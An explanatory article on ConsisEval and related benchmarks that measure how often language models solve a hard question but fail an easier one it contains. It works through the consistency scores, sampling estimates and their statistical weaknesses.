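# Language models that solve harder problems and fail easier ones

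## What does it mean to solve a harder problem and fail an easier one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a hard question correctly but get an easier question of the same kind wrong. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this behaviour, ConsisEval, and illustrates it with two school problems. In the easier one, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the model must find the total number of bedrooms. In the harder one, each bedroom also has two windows, and the model must find the total number of windows.

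There are 6 bedrooms and 12 windows. The obvious way to count the windows is to multiply 2 by 3 to get the number of bedrooms and then multiply by 2 again, so solving the hard problem includes solving the easy one. Two questions form an easy-hard pair when solving the easy one needs only part of what the hard one needs. It wouldn't be surprising for a model to get both questions right, both wrong, or only the easy one right. A reversal is when the model gets only the hard one right, which here means giving the right number of windows and the wrong number of bedrooms.

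### Chance and systematic reversals

A single reversal may mean very little, because every answer depends partly on chance. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked the same question twice can therefore produce different working and sometimes a different answer. For this reason, Yang and colleagues treat each attempt at a question as a random draw with a fixed probability of being correct. This is the model's success probability on that question. Researchers cannot observe it directly but can estimate it from the share of correct answers over many attempts.

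Even strong models often have a success probability well below 1 on a task. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models three attempts at each of 161 tasks that involve interpreting scientific images. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks. Models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once differed considerably in how consistently they repeated the success. Even three right answers out of three are weak evidence that a model will always succeed, because a model with a 0.8 chance of answering a question correctly will get all three attempts right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

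Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.95 on an easy question and 0.80 on the hard question paired with it. If it attempts each once, and the attempts are independent, it gets the hard one right and the easy one wrong with probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or one time in 25. This result is a chance reversal, because the model has a higher success probability on the easy question and fails it through bad luck in sampling.

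If the success probability on the easy question is only 0.30, the model produces a reversal 56% of the time (0.80 × 0.70), and further attempts will confirm that it does worse on the easier question. A systematic reversal is a reversal on a pair like this, where the model has a lower success probability on the easy question than on the hard one.

We can't tell which of these has happened from one right answer and one wrong answer, but we can from repeated attempts. If a model answers the easy question correctly with probability *a* and the hard one with probability *b*, a reversal has probability *b*(1 − *a*), and the opposite result, easy right and hard wrong, has probability *a*(1 − *b*). Multiplying out shows that reversals are more common than the opposite result exactly when *b* is greater than *a*. So if a model tries the same pair many times and reversals clearly outnumber the opposite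 result, the reversal is systematic. Yang and colleagues found pairs of mathematics questions for which even GPT-4, the most consistent model they tested, had a higher estimated chance of success on the hard question.

Whether a reversal counts as "systematic" depends partly on how the software samples tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is nearly the same every time and most success probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Almost any reversal then counts as systematic, even one that would disappear if the easy question were trivially reworded. The term means only that the failure recurs on that question under those conditions. The model may still have the skill and fail to apply it there.

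### Three senses of "easier"

All of this assumes that one question is easier than the other. Researchers use "easier" in at least three senses, and which of two questions is easier can depend on the sense.

John's houses illustrate containment. Yang and colleagues require the steps, knowledge or ability needed for the easy question to be a "proper subset" of those needed for the hard one, meaning that the hard question requires all of them and something more. A person can check this by reading the two questions, without data on who answers them correctly. A solver who has everything the hard question requires therefore also has everything the easy one requires.

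Containment does not guarantee that a model reached the right answer to the hard question through the expected steps. A solver can count John's windows without finding the total number of bedrooms, because three bedrooms with two windows each make six windows per house, and two houses make twelve. A model might also have seen the hard problem in its training text, or made two errors that cancelled out. Containment also leaves most pairs of questions unranked, such as a chess puzzle and a crossword clue.

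A question can also be easier in the sense that more people answer it correctly, or that people need less time or schooling to answer it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense for a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts that require common sense or ordinary perception but no expertise. Most users go by human difficulty when they decide what to hand over to a model, so failures on questions people find easy matter in practice. But human difficulty depends on human abilities. Following a rope with the eyes takes a person little effort because human vision is good at such tasks, and this does not show how hard the task is for a system that processes images differently.

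The choice of questions can also distort the results. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and such a failure would look absurd. Their benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models and finding weak spots, but it is a poor guide to how often models fail easy questions in general, because the selection favours questions they fail.

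A researcher with a large table of results can rank questions by difficulty without human judgement, calling one question easier than another if most models get it right more often. This works for any two questions on any subject, and a model that solves the harder one but fails the easier one differs from most other models. However, the ranking depends on which models are included, and two questions next to each other in it may have no steps in common. Errors in the answer key distort the ranking especially badly, because a trivial question marked against a wrong answer will look like the hardest in the set.

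Ranking questions by model results can also hide a failing that most models share. If nearly all of them counted John's windows correctly but miscounted his bedrooms, the bedroom question would rank as harder and the results would contain no reversal.

In an easy-hard pair, containment determines which question counts as easier. The success probability measures how difficult each question is for the model being tested. A systematic reversal occurs when the model is more likely to solve the question that containment classifies as harder.

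### Why a reversal is surprising

People routinely assume that someone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. A teacher who has watched a pupil solve quadratic equations doesn't check whether the pupil can add. If everyone who passes an item also passes every easier item, the results form a Guttman pattern, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman. Five questions allow 32 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only six fit: none right, the easiest right, the two easiest right, and so on up to all five. Someone who scores three must then have answered the three easiest questions correctly. If the answers need not follow a Guttman pattern, any of ten combinations could produce that score.

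Real test-takers do not fit the pattern perfectly, since they slip, guess and lose interest. A looser version requires only that a person be at least as likely to solve the easier question as the harder one. It allows for chance reversals, some of which will turn up in any long test, but not for systematic ones. Yang and colleagues hold that, carelessness aside, people would in theory never fail the easy question of a pair after solving the hard one. They did not test their questions on people, so this consistency is an assumption, and the rate of careless human reversals on these questions is unknown.

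When a person answers harder questions correctly but misses easier ones, educational testers treat it as a sign that the score may be misleading. They look for such patterns with person-fit statistics, which compare a person's answers with those expected from their estimated ability. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) notes that these statistics are used to detect test fraud and careless responses, among other things.

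### Reversals and uneven skills

A reversal occurs within one skill. The windows require the same arithmetic that the model gets wrong on the bedrooms. Models are also uneven across largely unrelated skills, and people can easily confuse this unevenness with reversals because both make a capable model look foolish.

The ActiveVision test of July 2026 is a clear case of unevenness. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes its 17 kinds of picture task, which require repeated looking, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following one rope through a tangle. Six leading models and three people attempted 85 items. The people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine items (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings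 for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5%.

More computation made little difference. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest multiplied the cost per item nearly a hundredfold and raised the score from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, the model scored no better with the picture than without it. Models that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, with most of the gains on tasks that code can reduce to measurement. The study was small, with 85 items and three participants, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

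None of these failures is a reversal. Writing a program does not involve tracing a rope, so success at programming gives no logical reason to expect success at tracing. The picture tasks are easier only for people, and are very hard for most models.

The ActiveVision scores predate the newest models, but those models show the same contrast. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a benchmark of research mathematics. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes the same model's answers to everyday questions about pictures. One asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf that has gaps between the books. GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly answered, on each of three attempts, that there was too little space. All three also said on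 every attempt that the taut chains of a horse-drawn plough were slack.

Elorian picked these questions as showpieces, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. But bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain nine identical wrong answers to one question.

Kelly and colleagues use the established term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of what models can do. In their test, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. A user who knows that models interpret images poorly can avoid giving them pictures or check their answers about pictures. Reversals are harder to plan around, because success on the hard question would lead a user to trust the model with the easy one.

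How much this matters depends on whether a model is judged by its accuracy or its reliability. Accuracy is the average share of questions it answers correctly. Reliability is how far a user can count on correct answers in a known range of use, which depends on where the errors fall and whether they recur. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean consistently correct output, and found that it can be well below accuracy. The five best models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but the average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every repeat and every close variant of a task right.

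## How does ConsisEval measure reversals, and what did it find?

Most benchmarks consist of unrelated questions, so their results cannot reveal a reversal. Yang and colleagues built ConsisEval from 732 pairs of easy and hard questions covering mathematics, programming and instruction following. They presented the work in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, and believed it was the first systematic study of the problem.

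### Building the pairs

The easy questions come from three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. ConsisEval uses the 298 problems from its test set that take exactly three steps, because longer ones would have been difficult to make harder. HumanEval contains tasks that involve writing a short Python function, which is then run against test cases. It is small, so ConsisEval includes all 164 tasks. IFEval contains instructions for writing text under constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and ConsisEval uses the 270 that have a single constraint.

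GPT-4 drafted the hard questions. The researchers gave it each easy question with its answer key, the containment requirement and examples of the rewriting they wanted. GPT-4 wrote several drafts for each easy question, and human annotators picked the best. The annotators then checked that the draft was harder in the required sense and that its answer key was correct, and revised it if it failed either check.

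The instruction-following pairs meet the containment requirement most clearly. In one pair, the easy task is to write a children's riddle about auspices without using commas, and the hard task also requires at least six sentences. Any riddle that passes the hard check also passes the easy one, so a model that solves the hard task could reuse its answer for the easy task.

In some of the mathematics pairs, the hard problem contains the easy one more loosely. In one easy problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the model must find how many fruits he has. He has 290 pears, so the answer is 490. The hard version adds oranges and apples, gives a price for each kind of fruit and asks for the total value. As with John's windows, a model can solve the hard problem without answering the easy one. It needs the 290 pears but not the total of 490, because each kind of fruit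 has its own price. The pair still qualifies on ability, since the hard problem also requires addition.

### The consistency score

The main measure is the consistency score (CS), the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the paired hard one correctly. As before, let *a* be the model's success probability on the easy question of a pair and *b* its success probability on the hard one. Then, summing over all pairs:

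CS = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ sum of *b*

The denominator is the expected number of hard questions the model answers correctly when it tries each one once. The numerator is the expected number of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly.

Multiplying *a* by *b* is valid only if the two answers are independent within a pair. They are, because the model receives the questions in separate conversations, so its answer to one can't affect its answer to the other. For a given pair, *a* and *b* are fixed numbers, like the biases of two weighted coins.

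The condition that the model solved the hard question changes how much each pair counts. If a pair is picked at random and we learn only that the model solved its hard question, the pair is more likely to be one the model does well on, so the model will probably do well on the easy question too. CS is a weighted average of the success probabilities on the easy questions, where the weight of each pair is the success probability on its hard question. If a model never solves a pair's hard question, that pair has no effect on the model's score, however badly the model does on the easy question.

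A little algebra shows what CS depends on. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of pairs gives the mean of *a* × *b* over the mean of *b*. The mean of a product equals the product of the two means plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when there is no such trend. Therefore:

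CS = mean of *a* + Cov(*a*, *b*) ÷ mean of *b*

The mean of *a* is the model's accuracy on the easy questions. Only the covariance term depends on how the questions are paired. This term raises CS above easy accuracy if the model does better on easy questions whose hard partners it also tends to solve. A model can therefore have a high CS because it is good at easy questions, even if its results on the two halves of a pair are unrelated.

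Three invented pairs show how this works.

| Pair | Easy (*a*) | Hard (*b*) | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

CS is 1.02 ÷ 1.2 = 0.85. The identity gives the same result. Easy accuracy is 0.70 and the covariance is 0.34 − (0.70 × 0.40) = 0.06, so CS is 0.70 + 0.06 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85.

Now suppose the model has a success probability of 0.3 on the easy question of pair 1 and 0.9 on the easy question of pair 3, with everything else unchanged. Its accuracy is still 70% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, so an ordinary benchmark would give it the same scores as before. But its reversals on pair 1 are now systematic, because it solves the hard question far more often than the easy one. Its CS drops to 0.50.

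CS does not separate chance reversals from systematic ones. A model with a success probability of 0.9 on every easy question and 0.5 on every hard one would have a CS of 0.9, and all its reversals would be chance reversals. A second model that always solves the same 90% of easy questions, never solves the rest, and has a success probability of 0.5 on every hard question would also have a CS of 0.9, but all its reversals would be systematic. A user could learn to avoid the second model's failures, since they recur on the same questions, but not the first model's.

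### Estimating the success probabilities

To estimate *a* and *b*, Yang and colleagues collected 20 answers to every question from models with roughly 7 or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

ConsisEval uses a shortcut called early stopping for larger models and those available only through a paid service, because they cost more to run. The model answers each question three times. If all three answers are wrong, it keeps trying until it gets the question right or has made 20 attempts. The estimated probability of success is again the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. The reasoning is that three attempts provide a good deal of information about a question the model nearly always solves, but a question it rarely solves needs many more attempts to distinguish a low success probability from zero.

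This saves a lot of money, but the estimates are coarse. They can only be 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on down to 1/20, or 0. A question with a true success probability of 0.9 usually gets an estimate of 1 and sometimes 2/3. If a model has a success probability of 0.9 on both questions of a pair, the hard question will get a higher estimate than the easy one about a fifth of the time by chance.

Early stopping also overestimates low success probabilities, because after three failures, sampling stops at the first success. A true value of 0.10 produces an average estimate of about 0.18, and a true value of 0.50 about 0.53. At 0.90 the bias is negligible. It therefore hardly affects GPT-4 on school mathematics, but it inflates the results of large models that perform poorly, such as Meta's Llama-2-70B, which solved an estimated 20.7% of the hard programming tasks. The smaller models got the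 full 20 attempts, so their estimates don't have this bias. The effect on CS is harder to predict, because inflated values of *a* raise it while inflated values of *b* give extra weight to pairs the model rarely solves.

The researchers also considered a more direct measure, the share of pairs on which the model is more likely to solve the easy question than the hard one, which would in effect have counted systematic reversals. They abandoned it because, when the two probabilities were close, finding out which was higher took too many attempts. Telling 0.95 from 0.90 with the usual statistical confidence takes more than 400 attempts at each question, or over half a million answers per model if every pair were that close.

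CS takes far fewer attempts to estimate because the errors largely cancel out across pairs. In a test with Llama-3-8B on the mathematics questions, the estimate stabilized after about five attempts per question. ConsisEval can therefore estimate fairly well how often a model produces reversals, but it does not reliably count the pairs on which they are systematic.

### Results for the models of 2024

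The study covered 19 chat models, all of them now long superseded. The table gives the CS, in percent, of six of them.

| Model | Code | Instructions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 74.7 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 63.1 | 75.6 | 57.9 | 65.5 |
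| Baichuan2-7B | 43.0 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 51.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, though its lead over Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus is too small to mean much. It may also have had a slight advantage on the hard questions, since GPT-4 had drafted them. When it solved a hard question, it failed the easy one about 3% of the time in mathematics and 12% of the time in programming. Baichuan2-7B had the lowest average. When it solved a hard question, it was about as likely to fail the easy one as to solve it, but it solved only 5% to 12.1% of the hard questions, depending on the domain.

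Better models usually had higher scores. Yang and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on the hard programming tasks and again by CS on the programming pairs. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.801, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The 19 models form 171 possible pairs of models, and the rankings disagree about which model is better in roughly 17 of them.

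Such a correlation is expected because easy accuracy is one of the two terms in CS, and models that do well on hard programming tasks also do well on easy ones. CS would rise with ability even if the covariance were zero for every model.

The covariance was positive almost everywhere, and CS was higher than easy accuracy for all 19 models. Models tended to do better on the easy questions whose harder versions they could also solve, as one would expect if both questions in a pair draw on the same skills. Yang and colleagues suggest that answering hard questions correctly "benefits answering easy questions". This goes too far if it means that one success helps cause the other, because the attempts were separate.

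The strength of this tendency varies between models with similar accuracy. On the instruction-following pairs, two small models, ChatGLM3-6B and Yi-6B, had almost the same accuracy on the easy instructions (36.6% and 37.4%) and on the hard ones (16.4% and 15.4%). Yet ChatGLM3-6B had a CS of 64.7, meaning it failed the easy instruction 35% of the time when it had solved the hard one, while Yi-6B had a CS of 76.0 and failed 24% of the time.

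Yang and colleagues themselves report a weaker exception. In mathematics, Claude 3 Opus was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on both the easy and the hard questions, but its CS was 0.2 points lower. A gap that small could easily be noise, with 298 pairs and mostly three attempts per question.

### The relative consistency score

Because CS depends so much on easy accuracy, Yang and colleagues also asked how consistent a model is for its level of ability. They imagined a set of models with the same success probability as the real one on every hard question and the same collection of success probabilities on the easy questions, but with the easy probabilities assigned to different pairs. The two versions of the three-pair example differ in this way.

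In such a set, CS is highest for the model whose best easy results fall on the same pairs as its best hard results, and lowest for the model with the opposite arrangement. In the three-pair example, these limits are 0.85 and 0.50. On the real data, the limits were sometimes close to 1 and 0, a range the researchers considered too wide to be useful, so they replaced the limits with two estimates based on rules of thumb.

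For the lower bound, they assumed that a very inconsistent model's results on easy and hard questions would be unrelated. The covariance is then zero, and the lower bound is simply easy accuracy. For the upper bound, they assumed that a very consistent model would do better on every easy question than on its hard partner by the same amount, namely the average gap between the two. The relative consistency score (RCS) is the model's position between these bounds, with 0 at the lower bound and 100 at the upper:

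RCS = 100 × (CS − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

The original three-pair example shows that neither bound is a true limit on the CS. The lower bound is 0.70. The average gap is 0.30, so the perfectly consistent model would have success probabilities of 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 on the easy questions, which gives an upper bound of 0.92 and an RCS of 69. But no probability can be 1.1, and the model's CS of 0.85 is already the highest that any arrangement of its results allows. Its RCS therefore suggests room for improvement that does not exist. The rearranged version has a CS of 0.50, which is below the lower bound and gives an RCS of −92.

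The formula also produces impossible probabilities in the real calculations. Claude 3 Opus averaged 93.7% on the hard mathematics questions and 96.5% on the easy ones, a gap of 2.8 points. For every hard question the model always solved, the formula adds this gap to 100%, giving a 102.8% probability of success on the paired easy question.

When the bounds are written out, the mean of *b* cancels and RCS simplifies to 100 × Cov(*a*, *b*) ÷ Var(*b*), where Var(*b*) is the variance of the success probabilities on the hard questions, a measure of how widely they are spread. This is 100 times the slope of the straight line that best predicts *a* from *b*. An RCS of 100 means that when a model's success probability is 10 points higher on one hard question than on another, its success probability on the easy partner is also 10 points higher on average. An RCS of 0 means that its results on the hard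 questions do not help predict its results on the easy ones.

This explains the odd RCS of 0.6 that Claude 3 Opus received in mathematics. Its CS there was about 96.5, among the highest in the study, but its easy accuracy was also 96.5, so the covariance was almost zero. The low RCS therefore does not mean that the model was inconsistent 99.4% of the time. A model that answered every easy question correctly would have a CS of 100, a covariance of exactly zero, and an RCS of 0.

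The low RCS does give some information about the few failures. Claude 3 Opus failed 3.5% of the easy mathematics questions, or about ten out of 298. The published figures imply that it solved the hard versions of those questions about 94% of the time, roughly its average for all hard questions, so failing an easy question did not make it more likely to fail the hard version. A strong model would show this pattern if the easy questions had wrong answer keys, or if it had a real weakness on the easy wording.

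GPT-4 Turbo's RCS of 54.4 in mathematics makes a small difference in questions solved look huge. The model failed the equivalent of about 11 easy questions and solved their hard partners about 78% of the time. If it had solved them at its average rate for hard questions, as Claude 3 Opus did at its own, it would have solved only about two more. The upper and lower bounds for Claude 3 Opus are just 1.6 points apart, so a handful of questions can move its RCS from one end of the scale to the other.

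The programming results show a similar problem on a larger scale. GPT-4 Turbo had a CS of 88.1 and an RCS of 34.8, while Llama-2-70B had a CS of 74.7 and an RCS of 81.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama-2-70B is notably consistent for its ability and that GPT-4 Turbo could improve considerably. That may be partly true, but much of the contrast could come from the ceiling on *a*. Llama-2-70B solved only 34.5% of the easy tasks, so *a* had plenty of room to rise with *b*. GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5%, and where it already solves the easy task nearly every time, *a* can barely rise further, however high *b* is.

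Early stopping makes RCS even less reliable for the strongest models. With only three attempts at most questions, the estimates of *b* have a higher variance than the true values, which raises the upper bound and lowers the RCS. In the paper's test with Llama-3-8B, RCS needed about 15 attempts per question to settle, three times as many as CS. RCS may be useful for comparing models of similar ability that have had the full 20 attempts, but it is a poor guide to whether GPT-4 Turbo is more consistent than a much weaker model.

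### Leaks and other limits

All these scores can change if a model has seen some of the questions during training. Yang and colleagues assume that a leak makes the model more likely to answer the leaked question correctly. If the easy question of a pair leaks, CS goes up, because *a* rises while the weights stay the same. They consider leaks of easy questions the greater risk, since those questions were already public, and they note OpenAI's report that a quarter of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. The published scores may therefore be too high.

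A leaked hard question gives its pair more weight in CS, so its effect on CS depends on how well the model does on the pair's easy question. In the three-pair example, suppose the hard question of pair 3 leaks and *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The model still has only a 0.3 chance of solving the easy question, so CS falls from 0.85 to 0.67. The model also now has a systematic reversal, because it has memorised the answer to the harder problem. If the hard question of pair 2 leaks instead and *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, CS rises slightly, to 0.87, because the model is good at that pair's easy question. On average, a leaked hard question lowers CS, since easy accuracy is usually below CS.

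The scores are also harder to interpret without a human baseline, which the researchers left out because they thought having people answer all the questions would take too long. If people slipped on 3% of the easy mathematics questions, regardless of how they did on the hard ones, their CS would be 97, about the same as the best models. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 96.8 therefore does not by itself show that it was less consistent than a person.

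CS also doesn't show which kinds of question cause the reversals. The researchers had to read individual cases to find out, and they report that different models had reversals on completely different questions. This is some evidence against faulty answer keys as the main cause, because a wrong key should cause every capable model to be marked wrong on the same question. But they don't give figures for the overlap, and a few wrong keys would still matter for models that fail only ten or so easy questions.

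### No rerun on newer models

Nobody appears to have published ConsisEval results for models released in 2025 or 2026. New results would be informative but hard to interpret. The best models of 2024 already solved about 96% of the easy mathematics questions, which leaves little room for improvement, and the hard questions may have leaked into training data over the past two years.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) cites ConsisEval as evidence that models fail easy problems while solving hard ones, but its own experiments test whether a model's internal activity contains information about a problem's difficulty. They cover 60 models and use problems from a different benchmark, Easy2HardBench.

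*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same containment principle to confidence. The test uses two-step questions in which the second step depends on the answer to the first. The easier version supplies the correct first answer and leaves only the second step. Anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer the easier version, so a model's confidence is inconsistent if it is higher for the whole question. But a model could always be at least as confident about the easier version and still get it wrong.

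The closest recent evidence on newer models comes from *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased versions of the same questions. Larger models and models that wrote out long reasoning first gave more stable answers, but many answers still changed with the wording. Because a paraphrase is supposed to be as hard as the original, these results do not show how often these models would solve a hard question but fail the easier one it contains.

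## What do other sets of linked easy and hard problems show?

ConsisEval mostly builds its hard questions by adding to easy ones. Other researchers have broken a hard question into parts, or rewritten one problem at different levels of difficulty. Models produce reversals on these sets too, but the reported rates range from under 1% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers link the questions and count the failures.

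### Complex science questions and their background

*Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) starts with 91 complex questions that people wrote about college textbooks in mathematics and science. GPT-4 Turbo broke each one into up to four simpler questions about procedures, then broke those into questions that require only recall. The resulting set, DepthQA, has 359 procedural questions and 1,121 recall questions. For example, one complex question is whether a matrix always has a basis of eigenvectors. A procedural question below it is how to determine whether a square matrix is diagonalizable, and a recall question below that is what a square matrix is.

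The model being tested answers every question in free text, and GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer for factual correctness from 1 to 5. "Backward discrepancy" is the amount by which the score on a simpler question falls short of the scores on the harder questions that build on it:

backward discrepancy = max(0, (mean score on the linked harder questions − score on the simpler question) ÷ 4)

Dividing the gap by 4, its largest possible value, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model that scores 5 on the harder question and 2 on the simpler one has a backward discrepancy of 0.75. If it does better on the simpler question, the value is 0. Ko and colleagues average only over cases where the mean score on the harder questions is above 4, which leaves out questions the model answers badly at both levels.

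The average fell from 0.134 for Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the eight models, to 0.044 for Llama 3 70B, the strongest. This average is the share of cases with any gap multiplied by the average size of those gaps, which the table gives in points on the grading scale.

| Model | Backward discrepancy | Cases with a gap | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.134 | 36.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.079 | 22.9% | 1.4 |
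| Llama 3 8B | 0.075 | 23.3% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.044 | 16.2% | 1.1 |

Most of the gaps for Llama 3 70B are too small to count as reversals. Its average gap between complex and procedural questions was 1.11 points. Scores are whole numbers, and nearly every procedural question is linked to just one complex question, so almost no gap can be smaller than one point. An average of 1.11 therefore means that about nine in ten gaps, or more, were exactly one point. In these cases the model typically scored 5 on the complex question and 4 on the simpler one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo gave a 4 to a generally sound answer about temperature scales that wrongly described Celsius as based on absolute zero.

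A one-point difference could also come from the grader. GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer once, at temperature 1, so it might have given the same answer a different score on another run. The researchers compared its scores with human scores on 100 answers and found good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But they had picked 20 answers at each score from 1 to 5, and it is easier to agree on such a varied sample than on the real data, where a good model gets mostly 4s and 5s. Three people who all graded the same 20 answers agreed less with one another (an alpha of 0.57).

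The case studies include some much larger gaps. Llama 3 70B scored 5 on a question about whether formulas like the quadratic formula exist for equations of higher degree. It named Cardano's method for cubic equations and Ferrari's for quartic ones, and correctly said that no general formula exists for degree five or higher. But it gave a wrong formula and scored 1 when asked to explain how to solve a quartic equation. In another case, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 7B could both explain why mathematicians describe tangles (arrangements of knotted strands) with continued fractions, but neither could describe how to construct the tangle for a given number.

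Ko and colleagues observe that the complex questions in such cases tend to call for a conceptual explanation, which a model may have memorised, while the simpler ones require it to carry out a procedure. They tested the role of memorisation by looking at the 20% of tokens in each answer that the model had considered least likely. If even these were fairly likely, they took this as a sign that the model had seen similar text in training. In the larger models, complex questions whose answers looked memorised leaned towards backward discrepancy, and those whose answers looked least memorised leaned the other way. (The paper mislabels the two groups at one point, but this reading follows from its definition.)

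This is weak evidence of memorisation. The measure comes from research on detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data, but Ko and colleagues apply it to text the model generated. A model also assigns high probability to stock phrases and to statements it is confident about, even if it has not memorised them.

DepthQA's main weakness as a source of easy-hard pairs is that a complex question often does not require what the simpler one asks for. For example, a student can know that Ferrari's method exists without being able to use it. Human annotators checked about a quarter of the set, partly for whether the simpler questions covered everything needed for the harder one. They found full coverage for 88% of the complex questions and 79% of the procedural ones. But they did not check whether the harder question needed everything the simpler ones asked for, which containment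 requires, so some of the discrepancies are probably cases of uneven skills.

### Composite problems and their parts

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already asking whether a system that answered a question correctly could also answer its parts. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three systems built to answer questions by combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. For example, they asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. They also asked separately which film this was and in what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days*, the correct film. One system correctly answered 1999 to the full question but identified the film as *True Lies*.

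On 1,000 questions that people had checked, the three systems got at least one part wrong in 50% to 60% of the questions they had answered correctly. Some of these failures came from strict marking, which required an exact match with the answer key. Accepting close matches lowered the rates to between 38% and 49%.

Tang and colleagues concluded that the systems were matching patterns in the text. The year 1999 appears close to the words "Guns N' Roses" in the article, so a system can answer the hard question without first identifying the film, even though the question's wording suggests that it must.

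*WE-MATH* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to models that accept images. It contains about 6,500 elementary mathematics problems with pictures, most of them about geometry and measurement. The researchers tested 17 models on a subset with 360 two-step problems, 165 three-step problems and the 1,215 one-step parts that experts had split them into.

When a composite problem is divided, each part includes the answers to the earlier ones. Suppose a composite problem shows a square with a perimeter of 12 cm and asks for its area. The first part would ask for the length of a side, and the second would state that the side is 3 cm and ask for the area. The last part always has the same question and answer as the composite problem, with more of the work already done. A model that can solve the composite problem could solve the last part by ignoring the earlier answers, so at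 least this part meets the containment requirement very well.

Qiao and colleagues call it "rote memorization" when a model solves the composite problem but fails a part:

rote memorization rate = solved composites with a failed part ÷ all solved composites

This rate is one minus a consistency score in which the "easy question" is the whole set of parts, and the model gets it right only by solving all of them. The rate therefore rises with the number of parts. Suppose a model has solved a composite problem and has a 0.9 chance of solving each part, independently of the others. It will fail at least one part 19% of the time with two parts (1 − 0.9²) and 27% of the time with three (1 − 0.9³), even though its ability on each part is the same in both cases.

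Because model answers are unstable, the researchers also report a "loose" version, which counts a case only if the model fails every part. The loose rate falls as parts are added, to 1% for two parts and 0.1% for three in the same example. This version is also very lenient, since a model that solves a three-step problem and only one of its three parts is credited with "complete mastery".

The choice between the two versions makes a large difference. The last row of the table gives approximate figures for a hypothetical model that guesses every answer at random.

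| Model | Composites solved (of 525) | Strict rate | Loose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 281 | 34.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4V | 240 | 47.9% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 185 | 65.9% | 13.0% |
| G-LLaVA-13B | 164 | 86.6% | 36.0% |
| Random guessing | 136 | 95% | 50% |

GPT-4o solved 281 composite problems. It failed at least one part of 96 of them, but every part of only three. The 281 problems had 634 parts in total, and the published counts imply that the model failed between 16% and 27% of those parts. It failed 27% of all the one-step problems. GPT-4o therefore did at least about as well on the parts of problems it had solved as on one-step problems in general, and possibly much better.

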